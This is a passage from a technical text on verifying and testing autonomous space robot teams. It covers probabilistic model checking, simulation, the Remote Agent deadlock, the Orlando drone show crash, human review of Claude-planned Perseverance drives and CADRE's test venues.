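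Researchers usually keep models of whole teams manageable by leaving things out. For example, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) used PRISM to model a swarm that picks up and drops off items. It counted 14 states with a robot in the "red zone" at a fire exit, or 7% of the model, which implies only about 200 states in total. (A share of the states is not a probability, so this doesn't mean that a robot blocks the exit 7% of the time.) A model that small can't follow every robot's position, so the researchers also simulated the swarm. In the simulation, a robot entered the red zone and the swarm broke a limit on crowding, so two methods with different weaknesses found the same danger at the exit.

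The choice between VIPARS and PRISM depends on which omission the approver can accept. VIPARS handles continuous movement and uncertain obstacles but drops unlikely branches. PRISM keeps even a one-in-a-million event if the model includes it, but the model must divide space and time into steps coarse enough for the computer to handle.

Engineers increasingly use model checkers to generate plans as well as check them, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025). One system uses this technique to plan how underwater vehicles collect data from sensor networks. Each plan comes with a probability of success, but that probability comes from the same model as the plan, so the approver still needs a check that uses different assumptions.

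### Monte Carlo simulation

In a Monte Carlo simulation, engineers run a simulated mission many times with random variations in things such as wheel slip, sunlight and sensor noise. The simulator can run the robots' actual software, including parts too complicated for a model checker. The number of runs depends on the precision the approver wants. To estimate a probability p to within ±e, with 95% confidence, the engineers need about

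n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

runs. Estimating a loss rate near 3% to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 runs, or 75 minutes at one second each.

Statistical model checking simulates missions only until there is enough evidence that a formal property, as in model checking, holds or fails. *AS2FM* (2025) describes a tool that does this for robots running ROS 2, a widely used software framework. The paper reports that the method can handle larger systems than a full search can and finds unusual cases faster than ordinary testing, but can still miss rare ones.

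Engineers who run Monte Carlo simulations after the probabilistic check can use its results to choose which cases to simulate. If the model checker finds that most losses follow a late start in poor light, they can simulate more late starts, then weight the results by how often such starts occur in practice.

### Human review of an AI-planned Mars drive

Perseverance's AI-planned drives of 8 and 10 December 2025 show what people can add after a detailed simulation. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how JPL engineers gave the company's Claude model data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude studied overhead images, built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL adds that Claude had data on the slope of the ground.

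The engineers then simulated the drives to check that the commands suited the flight software and to see where the rover would go and what hazards it might meet. The 500,000 telemetry variables they checked indicate how detailed the simulation was, not how many situations it covered.

The engineers made only minor changes when they reviewed the route. Where it passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the drivers divided it into shorter segments, because images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly. Sand can end a mission, and NASA's Spirit rover never got out of a sand trap it drove into in 2009.

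The engineers caught this because they had information the planner lacked. A reviewer who sees only the planner's inputs and a simulation built from them is much less likely to do so. An approver should therefore ask what the reviewers looked at that the planner did not.

Checks need repeating after reviewers correct a plan, because even a small correction can invalidate the earlier results. In one of the single-robot missions that Lyons and colleagues studied, VIPARS predicted that a robot relying only on its wheel measurements would always collide. After they moved the final waypoints by 15 centimetres, it predicted that the robot would finish. A change of that size could also make a safe route unsafe.

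The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes. If they use the saved time for more drives, they will also have more plans to review.

### The Orlando drone show

A plan can pass every check and still fail if the robots receive something else. On 21 December 2024, 500 drones were due to fly in a light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. They could decide almost nothing locally, since each was supposed to follow a stored path. Soon after take-off, drones collided and fell. One hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

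According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on the accident, about five drones would not accept their launch data shortly before the show. The crew worked on the wireless network and restarted the whole fleet. All systems then showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. But nobody had sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. The green light showed that a drone was ready to fly but did not confirm that it had the right path.

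The NTSB published its final report in September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports that investigators found the show's centre about 5 metres out of place and its heading about 7° off. The show moved about 18 metres closer to the audience. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The buffer on the geofence, the virtual boundary around the show, was also wrong. The operator, Sky Elements, had cut its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre twelve days earlier, but the pilot had not updated the laptop.

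The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings.

A syntax check would not have helped, because every setting was valid in itself. The wrong heading was still an allowed value, and 5 metres had recently been the company's standard. Someone had to compare the settings with the ground. A crew member could have found the 7° rotation by measuring two known points, because it moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. Comparing the file read back from each drone with the approved version would have revealed the missing paths.

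Time pressure made such checks less likely. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the pilot later said another five or ten minutes and one more pass through the checklist might have prevented the crash. Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots at each show, signed checklists, independent verification and locked flight settings. For a rover team, the equivalent is to repeat the comparison after every restart or late change, since either can leave the stored plan different from the approved one.

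### Departures from the checked path

The Orlando drones were supposed to follow their paths exactly. Robots with local decision authority are allowed to leave theirs, and checking the planned path does not check the alternatives. Perseverance, for example, can steer itself around obstacles between waypoints, so the engineers who simulated its route had checked only one of the routes it was allowed to drive.

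Rover A's energy plan shows how much this can matter. The planned path left 50 Wh above the reserve. Now suppose that a reroute costs up to 15 Wh extra, a wait costs 5 Wh for heating, and a refusal saves the 20 Wh of the measurement. Of A's 1,024 possible histories, 21 break the reserve:

- the one with five reroutes;
- ten with four reroutes and either a wait or a normal drive;
- ten with three reroutes and two waits.

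Every one of these histories consists of choices that A's role allows.

On easy ground, Monte Carlo simulation would probably miss the missions in which A breaks the reserve. If A reroutes at 5% of decision points, waits at 5% and refuses at 5%, it breaks the reserve in about 3 missions in 100,000. Engineers would need about 95,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. On rough ground, where A might reroute half the time, it breaks the reserve in 17.5% of missions.

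The approver can deal with this in two ways. One is the 17-minute run through all 1,024 histories, using the highest cost of each choice. The other is to give A an allowance. Waits and reroutes may use at most 50 Wh in total, and A must refuse any measurement that would take it over. The approver then needs only one sum:

200 + 100 + 50 = 350 Wh,

which leaves exactly the 150 Wh reserve.

The approver has to check the ground in the same way as energy. If A may leave a 200-metre path by up to 10 metres on either side, the approver has to check a strip of about 4,000 square metres for slopes and rocks. The approver should also widen the strip by the possible error in A's position estimate. A must be able to get back to the path, or on to the next site, from anywhere in the strip it may enter, because a dead end with gentle slopes would pass a slope check but could still trap the rover.

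A probabilistic model can also include accidental departures. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a PRISM model of a robot that visits four waypoints and measures radiation. At every step, the robot has some chance of entering a forbidden zone. It abandons the mission if its battery falls too low, and a separate safety controller limits its speed and changes its mode of operation according to the radiation. If, for illustration, the chance of entering the zone were 1% at each of four steps, the chance of entering it at least once would be 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%. PRISM can calculate such totals for much more complicated missions, but someone has to supply the probability for each step, and only tests on similar ground can show whether it is right.

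VIPARS also covers some departures from the planned path, because it analyses the program that makes the robot swerve as well as the path itself. But it covers only departures caused by obstacles that someone has listed as possible. An unlisted boulder could send the robot somewhere VIPARS has not analysed.

An approver who accepts an allowance or a strip instead of checking 1,024 histories relies on the rover's software to enforce it. If a programming error lets A reroute after it has used its 50 Wh, the sum no longer holds, and checking the plan alone would not reveal the error.

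## Verifying the software that decides

An error like that would be in the rover's executive, the software that runs its tasks. If the rover can also replan, its planner will make plans after the reviewers have finished. The approver then has to ask whether the software could ever produce a bad plan or execute a good one incorrectly.

The planner's model needs the same attention as its code. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers can measure how much of a program their tests cover, but need equivalent measures for models.

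### Remote Agent before its flight

Remote Agent, the program that took control of Deep Space One in May 1999, had a planner and an executive on board. The executive acted on the planner's output without anyone on the ground reviewing it first. A third component, Livingstone, used sensor data to diagnose faults and suggest repairs.

Two years earlier, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker for programs whose parts run at the same time. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the work. The executive ran many tasks at once, and one might need the camera on while another needed it off. Each task therefore had to lock a property, such as "camera on", in a shared table before relying on it. A background process, the daemon, compared this table with a database of the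 spacecraft's actual state and interrupted any task whose locked property no longer held.

SPIN could not process LISP, the executive's programming language, so the group hand-wrote a 500-line model of about 3,000 lines of the code. The model kept the operations on the lock table and left out most other details. Writing it took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. Each SPIN run lasted at most 20 seconds and explored up to 200,000 states.

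The group checked two properties. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and if a locked property failed, every task that depended on it had to stop eventually. The group found five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The paper's summary describes all five as concurrency errors, which appear only when simultaneous processes act in an unlucky order, but its detailed account describes only four that way. The developers agreed that testing would probably have missed them.

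All five errors were in the LISP code as well as the model. But the group never proved that the model preserved every error in the original program, so the group may have missed others. Developers can confirm a reported error by looking at the code, but when the model shows no errors, they have to rely on how closely it matches the program.

### How the race happens

One of the errors was a race condition, in which the result depends on which process acts first. For example, a rover might have two processes, Drive and Camera. Drive takes the rover to a site, signals "arrived" and waits for a picture. Camera waits for "arrived", takes the picture and signals "done".

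A signal wakes a process that is already asleep. It also adds one to a counter, so that a process that was busy at the time can find out later that it missed something. Before going to sleep, each process compares the counter with the last value it saw, and sleeps only if the two match. The precaution fails in this sequence:

1. Camera reads the "arrived" counter. It is still 0, so Camera decides to sleep.
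2. Before Camera falls asleep, the processor switches to Drive.
3. Drive reaches the site, raises the counter to 1 and signals "arrived". Camera isn't asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
4. Drive reads the "done" counter, finds it still at 0 and goes to sleep.
5. The processor returns to Camera, which acts on its earlier decision and goes to sleep.

Each process now waits for a signal that only the other can send. Camera would have noticed the new count if Drive had signalled before step 1, and would have woken if Drive had signalled after step 5. The signal is lost only when Drive sends it between Camera's check and its sleep. Putting both steps in a critical section, a stretch of code that a process must finish without interruption, fixes the problem.

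Suppose the gap lasts 10 microseconds and the signal is equally likely to arrive at any moment during a ten-second wait. The chance of a deadlock is then one in a million per visit, and engineers would need about three million simulated visits for a 95% chance of seeing one. A model checker needs to consider only three cases, with the signal arriving before, during or after the gap.

### The deadlock in flight

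*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) gives the flight team's account. Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday, 17 May. At about seven the next morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had not told the ion engine to stop thrusting. The spacecraft was healthy, but two of the executive's processes were each waiting for the other. The team collected what information it could through low-level commands and ended the run. By late afternoon, the team had traced the fault to a missing critical section.

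The flaw had the same pattern as the one found with SPIN in the daemon in 1997, but it was in another part of the software. It had never caused a deadlock in more than 300 hours of system tests. The Ames group had missed it because the developers wrote that code after the 1997 study ended. The study was also meant to try out model checking, and the group had neither the mandate nor the staff to check the whole executive. An approver who hears that a program has been model-checked should ask which parts and which version were checked.

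After the deadlock, the Ames group offered its help. On Friday the flight team gave the group the source code without saying where the error was, and challenged it to see how long its methods would take to find the error. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others modelled the suspect part in Java, and by Sunday morning their model checker had found the deadlock. The group relied heavily on its human readers, several of whom recognised the pattern from 1997, and the model checker then proved their suspicion correct.

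Meanwhile, the flight team had written a repair, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had undergone little testing and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in the remaining six-hour run. The team prepared a fallback in case it did, flew the original program on Friday and met the remaining objectives. People on the project had grown steadily warier of repairs. From January 1999 a board voted on every proposed change to the code, and it rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. If a mission can avoid the conditions that trigger a known bug, keeping the bug may be safer than flying an untested repair.

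### Testing the planner's output

The planner needed a different kind of check. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) explain in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that a planner can fail by producing an incorrect plan or by not finding a plan in time. The Remote Agent planner had billions of possible inputs.

The testers described the inputs with 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time and how long the spacecraft took to turn, and chose a few values for each. One set of tests included every pair of values at least once. The number of tests needed grows slowly as parameters are added, and a few hundred can cover 80 parameters. Another set started from a case that worked and changed one value at a time, which made it easier to trace the cause of a failure.

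A program called a test oracle judged the plans. Comparing them only with the planner's own model would have been circular. The testers therefore wrote separate requirements in formal logic and asked spacecraft engineers to review them in English. The oracle also checked that the planner obeyed its model, using rules of the form

A → (B ∧ R(A, B)).

If a plan includes activity A, it must also include activity B, and the two must satisfy the time relation R. For a camera that needs warming, A could be taking a picture, B turning on the heater, and R a gap of at least 20 minutes between them.

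A round of 289 tests took almost six weeks of work, but only a tenth of a week of that was running the tests. People spent three weeks updating the tests and tools, mostly because the planner's inputs kept changing, and another week and a half reviewing results.

The two sets of tests caught 88% of the known bugs that led to incorrect or missing plans. They missed one bug that needed a particular combination of three values, which pairwise testing may not include. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. Then the mission cut the main scenario from six days to two, which left less slack between activities, and the planner sometimes ran out of time. Nayak and colleagues report that the team added 88 tests covering possible start times for replanning. These tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would find no plan for about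 0.5% of possible start times. The team wrote a contingency procedure for when this happened.

In flight, the planner solved a problem that nobody had tested, because its list of asteroid targets differed from the one used on the ground. The team noticed only when the planner's search took an unfamiliar course, though the resulting plan was correct. The planner showed no faults during the experiment, but two short runs in space were too little to establish how reliable it was. Smith and colleagues had no objective measure of how much of its possible behaviour they had tested, and thought their testing probably still had gaps.

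### Checking what an agent chooses

Verification is easier if designers separate the software that makes high-level decisions from the software that steers the wheels. They can write the decision-making part as an agent program, which consists of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored piece of information, such as "the slope is steep", that may be wrong. The program selects a plan that suits its current beliefs and goals.

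Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, propose checking these choices instead of their effects on the world. A conventional safety property is G ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. They replace it with G B(¬bad), where B means "the agent believes". For survey rover A, a property of this kind might be

G(B(steep) → ¬drive).

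Whenever A believes the slope is too steep, it does not choose to drive.

The checker tries every combination of information the agent could receive, so it doesn't need a model of the ground. If A has three yes-or-no inputs (steep slope, low battery and open relay slot), there are eight combinations at each decision and 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences over five decisions. For a team, engineers can check each robot's agent separately and combine the results with assume-guarantee arguments.

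The proof does not show that the beliefs are true. If A's tilt sensor reads low, A can drive up a dangerous slope without violating the property. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that a proof about the real world would depend on many assumptions about how the world behaves, and that these tend to be hidden from users inside the model. Their approach leaves the sensors and motor control to other methods, so an approver also needs evidence from those.

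Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) can check the agent program by running its actual code through every possible execution, so nobody has to write a separate model and show that it matches the code. This is much slower than checking a model, but *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the check happens before deployment and so does not slow the robot. AJPF works only with programs in suitable agent languages, such as Gwendolen. Designers can limit the work by putting only the safety decisions into such a program. *Safe-ROS* (2025) does this, using AJPF to verify an agent that acts as a robot's safety component.

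### Two studies of simulated rovers

Most robots also contain software that AJPF cannot check. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) applies a different verification method to each part of a simulated rover. The rover patrolled waypoints, skipped any with high radiation and was supposed to keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind.

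| Part | Method | Result | What the method examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that chooses waypoints | AJPF | After choosing to go to a waypoint, the agent eventually believes it is there | The program itself |
| Agent's response to its surroundings | Dafny, a program verifier | The rover takes no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready, and is never at waypoint B when radiation there is too high | A model written in Dafny |
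| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker | Each instruction starts on the right controller and eventually gets a result | A model based on the code |
| Assumptions about wind and radiation | Run-time monitor | The monitor reports readings that break the Dafny model's assumptions | The running system, one run at a time |

Only the first result is a proof about the program that controls the simulated rover, and it concerns what the agent believes. If the wheels slipped, the agent might believe it had reached waypoint A while still several metres away. The Dafny and FDR4 results hold for the rover only if the models match its code. The rest of the software was written in C++ and Python, and Cardoso and colleagues considered it infeasible at the time to verify that code directly by proof. They also assumed that the battery would always hold enough charge, so none of the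 results covers the reserve that a survey rover has to keep.

They also had no way to combine the four results into one conclusion about the rover. *Verification for space robotics*, in which Cardoso and colleagues describe related work, presents a simple score for a rover with four software components. The score is based on whether engineers can apply testing, simulation and formal methods to each component. They can in nine of the twelve cases, which gives a "confidence measure" of 75%. This measure only counts applicable methods, so an approver should not read it as a 75% chance that the rover will work.

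The same chapter describes the verification of an astronaut-rover team. The researchers modelled a working day outside a lunar or Martian base in Brahms, a language that NASA has used to describe how people and robots work together. The astronaut could choose between construction, surveying, filmed activities and other jobs. A program then translated the Brahms model for SPIN, which checked four requirements:

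- The rover does its own geological survey when the astronaut doesn't need help.
- It helps with construction.
- It films the astronaut leaving the base.
- It monitors the base while the astronaut is inside.

SPIN found no violations, whatever the astronaut chose. This proof covers a translated model of a team, not the control software of any rover. It depends on the translation being correct and on how well the model represents astronauts. The researchers had tested the translator on other human-robot scenarios. The formal properties are also weaker than the English requirements. For construction, SPIN showed that the rover would eventually adopt the goal of helping, but did not show that it would arrive or help.

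With several rovers, the requirement needs more careful wording. "Rover 1, 2 or 3 will help" is also true if all three abandon their surveys and go to the astronaut. If only one rover should go, to save power, the requirement has to specify exactly one.

### Why few space missions use formal proofs

In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (2022), Steve Chien of JPL reviewed autonomy software on NASA missions and found that engineers had relied mainly on testing and human review. Most used only one kind of formal method, static analysers, which scan code for common mistakes without running it. Remote Agent and Curiosity were exceptions. Curiosity's developers used SPIN on critical code with parallel processes. Chien identifies four obstacles.

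The first difficulty is specification. To prove that a planner makes only valid plans, engineers need formal descriptions of its model, its planning method and what counts as valid. Much of this material is useful only for the proof, and any of it may contain errors.

Space missions are also difficult to represent formally. They involve positions, pointing directions, continuous quantities such as battery charge, and clocks with different resolutions. Each of these is difficult to handle with formal tools, and a mission may need them all at once.

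Proofs can also be intractable, because they often require searching a number of states that grows exponentially. Engineers can search some of those states for violations, but a partial search can't show that there are none.

Finally, the work takes expertise. World-class specialists carried out the SPIN analysis for Curiosity, and few missions have such people.

Chien nevertheless thinks formal methods may offer the best chance of reliable autonomy, because the alternatives scale worse. As software becomes more complex, the number of test cases grows rapidly and reviewers can no longer keep up. He also cites historical figures for defects remaining after release. The Space Shuttle's avionics software had 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code, even after exceptionally thorough checking. Leading software companies had 0.2, a broad survey found 1.4, and a survey of military systems found between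 5 and 55.

These figures describe older software, so they give a sense of scale but don't predict the defect rate of a new rover's software. The on-board planner that JPL was preparing for Perseverance in 2022 had about 56,000 lines. At the Shuttle's rate it would contain about six defects, and at the broad survey's rate about 78. The figures do not show how many of these defects would be dangerous, or how many a proof would have caught.

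The Autonomous Sciencecraft software, one of Chien's examples, shows how far testing and review can go. It had over 100,000 lines of code and helped run NASA's Earth Observing One satellite from 2004 to 2017. Its developers tested it extensively, studied more than 80 ways it could harm the spacecraft, and made several layers of software enforce the same operating rules. Most of the problems that occurred came from how the whole system fitted together, not from basic coding errors, so a proof about one program could easily have missed them.

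### Planners built on learned models

In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report from a research workshop that modelling languages still can't express everything that autonomous systems do. Researchers also have no settled way to combine evidence from different methods, or to specify what a vision system must get right.

Learned planners add another difficulty because a neural network's behaviour depends on numerical values set in training, so a reviewer has no written rules to inspect. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes checks on single decisions by networks that learned through trial and error. For example, a checker can try to prove that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead will never choose "forward", even if its sensor readings are off by a stated amount. Such a proof applies to the trained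 network itself but doesn't cover the combined effect of successive decisions, so a robot could pass the check at every step and still drive into a dead end.

In the worst case, the computing time for such proofs grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) deals with this by keeping the network small. That isn't possible for many planners that generate whole routes. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025), verification tools can handle a few hundred neurons, the basic units of a network, while these planners often have millions.

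Nath and colleagues avoid verifying the large planner. They take sample routes from it and train a small network to steer the robot along them. They then calculate every position the robot could reach while following each route, and keep the provably safe routes in a library. During operation, the robot uses this library to imitate the large planner's choices where it can do so safely. The proof covers the small network, the stored routes and a mathematical model of how the robot moves, but not new routes from the large planner.

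Other researchers train a network to produce a safety certificate, a function that indicates which states are safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) warns that a learned certificate guarantees nothing until someone verifies it. Engineers can verify it by sampling many runs, which gives an upper bound on how often violations occur but may miss the worst case. They can also calculate the worst case, which requires tracking whole sets of possible states through the network. Sampling could support a criterion such as the survey mission's 3% limit, but a rule that a rover must never break needs the worst-case calculation.

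*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) discusses designs in which a separate program checks a learned planner's decisions. To check a vision-language model, which works with both images and text, in this way, engineers have to turn loosely worded safety rules into exact logic. The checking program may itself misread a situation or invent details, so an approver would need to test it too, for example with plans already known to be unsafe.

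## Testing the team in simulation and on hardware

A team's behavior depends on its clocks, radios, wheels and batteries as well as its planner, but a program that checks the planner's output doesn't test those other parts. Engineers run the team to see how all of them work together. Each run follows only one of the survey rovers' billion or more possible histories, so engineers have to choose carefully where to test and which cases to run.

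### Choosing a venue

Test venues range from a program on a laptop to the flight robots themselves. Cost limits the number of runs, from thousands in the cheapest venues to a handful in the most expensive, so engineers should save the expensive venues for questions that cheaper ones can't answer. For example, a laptop simulation can show whether the planner reschedules sensibly after a failed drive, but not whether the robot's own processor computes the new schedule in time.

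Some questions are better tested in simulation than on real hardware. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) reports that the team behind NASA's VIPER lunar rover used the Gazebo simulator because nobody could build a rover that would behave on Earth as it would on the Moon. The team added lunar gravity, terrain and lighting to the simulator, as well as camera lens flare, and used it to test almost all of the rover's software.

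Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, reviewed 247 papers on testing robots and found that friction, sensor noise and the way materials deform are hard to simulate. Research has nevertheless concentrated on simulation, with 43 papers in the review, compared with 13 on real-world tests and only seven on integration tests, which check whether separately built parts work together.

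### CADRE's five venues

CADRE is a team of three lunar rovers and a base station. Its engineers tested the planning software in five venues, and Rabideau and colleagues describe what each venue added.

| Venue | What engineers could check there for the first time | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot planning | Whether the planner builds a valid schedule from a given starting state | Any execution of the schedule |
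| Simple simulation | How the team responds when tasks run late or fail | Flight software and flight-type processors |
| Networked processors ("Dragonfarm") | Whether the full flight software works on the rovers' type of processor | Radios, wheels and real ground |
| Development rovers | Whether the team can drive outdoors among rocks and craters | Temperature and charge sensors, and a fourth team member |
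| Flight rovers | How the planner handles real temperature and charge readings | Rough ground |

In one-shot planning, engineers gave the planner a set of tasks and a starting state, and it returned a single schedule. The simple simulator then "executed" the schedule. For each task, it waited an appropriate time, returned the code the flight software would return for success or failure, and updated the rover's battery charge and temperature. An operator could make a task finish early, finish late or fail.

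The simulator took those battery and temperature changes from the planner's own task descriptions, so engineers needed real hardware to find out whether a description understated the power needed for a drive.

### The test matrix

The engineers chose their simulation cases by crossing six tasks with five ways in which a task can run.

| Task | As planned | Starts late | Finishes late | Finishes early | Fails |
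|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send maps to the leader | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Plan for the team | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Drive in formation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Drive to explore | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Stop a drive early | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Go to sleep | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |

Each kind of deviation can disturb the schedule differently. A drive that finishes late pushes later tasks towards the half-hourly shutdown, while one that finishes early leaves time that the planner could use. If the planning task fails, the rovers have no routes to drive. The engineers checked that both the planner and the rover's controller responded properly in each of the 22 cases.

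The eight blanks are assumptions, and an approver should examine them as closely as the ticks. Rabideau and colleagues explain most of them. Sending maps comes first, so no earlier task can delay it. They also don't expect stopping or sleeping to fail or vary in length. They don't explain why team planning has no tick for a late start, although late maps would delay it. The runs in which the maps finished late may have covered this case.

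The most important assumption is that a stop never fails. If one did, CADRE's hardware timer would still shut the rover down, but possibly not for 25 minutes. At 3 centimetres per second, a rover could drive 45 metres in that time.

These simulations revealed several bugs in which a task's definition led to unwanted behaviour during execution or rescheduling. Rabideau and colleagues don't describe the bugs individually. In a later presentation, they concluded that exhaustively exploring the possible execution paths can uncover brittleness and bugs in the task definitions.

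The matrix covers every case in which one task changes, but none in which two do. Two tasks in the same experiment can deviate in up to 86 combinations, such as late maps followed by a failed drive. That count doesn't distinguish between rovers or account for which team member is the leader. Engineers could test all 86 in a simple simulator, but they could hardly do so with rovers in a yard.

### From processors to rovers

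Dragonfarm is a set of the same processor modules that the rovers carry, linked by Ethernet cables. Engineers used it to run the complete flight software through both of CADRE's experiments, exploration and formation driving, with various leaders, participants and starting conditions. The cables made testing convenient but can't reproduce a radio link that fades when a rover drives behind a rock.

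The development rovers have the same computers and motors as the flight rovers but fewer sensors. Engineers drove them in the Mars Yard, an outdoor area of sand and rocks at JPL. According to JPL's *NASA's Network of Small Moon-Bound Rovers Is Ready to Roll*, tests with two of these rovers in August 2023 confirmed that the hardware and software could work together to accomplish key goals.

The exploration tests covered areas from 6 × 6 metres to 22 × 13 metres. In the formation tests, the goal was 6 to 20 metres away. Operators on the Moon will typically set goals tens of metres away, so the formation tests covered only the shorter end of the expected range.

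The rovers woke up, loaded their experiment and replanned without help. When one rover could not follow its corridor, the software stopped the whole team and made a new plan. The engineers also changed the leader partway through experiments and checked that the rovers' stored information survived the sleep periods. Some tests took place at night, and Shelton (2025) explains that the engineers used spotlights to imitate the harsh light on the Moon and check the rovers' vision.

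The flight rovers had to stay in a cleanroom, under strict handling rules. In the longest tests, they stood still while their hardware timers ran at least 18 consecutive half-hour wake-sleep cycles, lasting more than nine hours in total. The planner used real temperature and charge readings. It shortened tasks as the readings approached their limits and stopped experiments when they crossed one. The engineers also checked how it responded to sudden drops in charge, temperature spikes and team members entering safe mode. All four team members took part, whereas the development hardware provided only three.

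The flight rovers also drove in the cleanroom. *Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration (CADRE)* (Rossi and de la Croix, 2024) reports a successful formation drive with the base station as leader. The floor was slippery, and the rovers drifted out of formation. They reported this to the leader, which replanned, and the drive continued. In a second experiment, the team stopped when one rover's charge fell too low. In a third, it planned a route around an obstacle that was not on its map. Operators started each experiment but did not intervene.

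### What no venue combined

The full flight team never drove outdoors. The flight rovers had temperature and charge sensors but were tested only on a smooth floor, while the development rovers were tested on rough ground but lacked those sensors. Climbing over rocks takes more motor power, which drains the battery and heats the rover, and the planner may then need to shorten the drive. Engineers tested the planner's response to low charge and the rovers' ability to cross rocks, but no venue let them test the whole sequence.

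Testing leaves a similar gap for lunar heat. The planner predicts processor temperature using a model that Rabideau and colleagues built from simulations with the Sun at angles from 20° to 90°. The simulated temperature changed quickly for about two minutes and then levelled off, but the planner assumes a constant rate. The designers decided that frequent replanning would correct the error well enough. Cleanroom tests can't show whether that works in the heat of lunar noon. Shelton describes thermal vacuum chamber tests showing that the stereo cameras stay calibrated when hot, but that result doesn't validate the planner's temperature model.

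An approver could reduce the first gap by recording power readings on an outdoor drive and replaying them on Dragonfarm as if they came from the flight sensors. The planner would then have to plan around realistic battery drain, although its decisions could not change the recorded drive.

### Thousands of tests, then ten, then eight

In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) recommend closed-loop tests, in which each decision changes what the software observes next. They explain that replaying recorded data isn't enough because the data doesn't respond to the software's decisions. If the software turns left when the recorded vehicle turned right, the next reading still shows the result of a right turn.

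They used such tests on a neural network that chose where a small satellite should point. The network had to keep a sensor aimed in a given direction and at least 45° from the Sun. The satellite flew alone, so the tests did not cover late messages, changes of leader or conflicts between robots.

| Level | Number of tests | What it added | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook physics simulation | Thousands | A cheap search for weaknesses in the network | None described individually |
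| Processor in the loop | 10 | The satellite's processor, exchanging messages with a simulator | Commands came too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and the calculation of pointing commands had an error |
| Hardware in the loop | 8 | A duplicate of the satellite's control board, driving reaction wheels | None described individually |

Eight or ten tests can't establish a low failure rate. By the formula for trials without a failure, ten support only a claim that the rate is below 26%, and eight a claim that it is below 31%. These tests are useful for finding errors that show up almost every time, such as commands that arrive too fast. Rare errors have to be found in the simulations that are quick to run, where Hobbs and colleagues tested combinations of conditions and used adaptive stress testing, which searches for disturbances that make the system fail.

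After the flight, Hobbs and colleagues repeated the ground tests with the satellite's actual starting position. The simulated pointing was within 5° of the real pointing most of the time, with the largest differences after big turns. This shows that the simulators were accurate when given the right starting conditions, but not that they could have predicted the flight beforehand. The researchers say that exact prediction is nearly impossible.

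For future missions, they advise using the simplest simulation for rapid development, processor tests for timing and interfaces, and hardware tests for the riskiest cases or the final design. A robot team also needs an early step to test interactions between robots, because many of its faults come from them. CADRE's simple simulator could reproduce such interactions without flight hardware.

### Judging an action that nobody scripted

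Chur and colleagues divide a test case into four parts: the conditions before the test, the input, the expected outcome and the conditions afterwards. The expected outcome is hard to write for a robot that makes its own decisions. If a tester specifies one route, the robot may fail the test by finding a better one. Before the run, the tester should instead list the acceptable outcomes, since almost any action can look reasonable to someone who knows how the test ended.

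For CADRE's formation drive, a suitable expectation is that if any rover can't stay in its corridor, the others stop and the leader makes a new plan. By that standard, the drive on the slippery floor succeeded even though the rovers lost their formation.

To judge a single decision, the tester needs to know what the robot measured and what was true. Suppose survey rover B must refuse to drive on slopes above 15°, and the tester has measured the test slope independently.

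| True slope | B's reading | B's action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 18° | Refuses | Correct |
| 10° | 18° | Refuses | The decision follows the rule, but the sensor is wrong |
| 18° | 10° | Drives and arrives safely | A misleading pass: B broke the limit without knowing it |
| 10° | 10° | Refuses | Allowed, but the tester should find out why |

In the third case, a tester who records only whether B arrived will count the run as a success. The tester needs the independent measurement to see that B arrived by luck.

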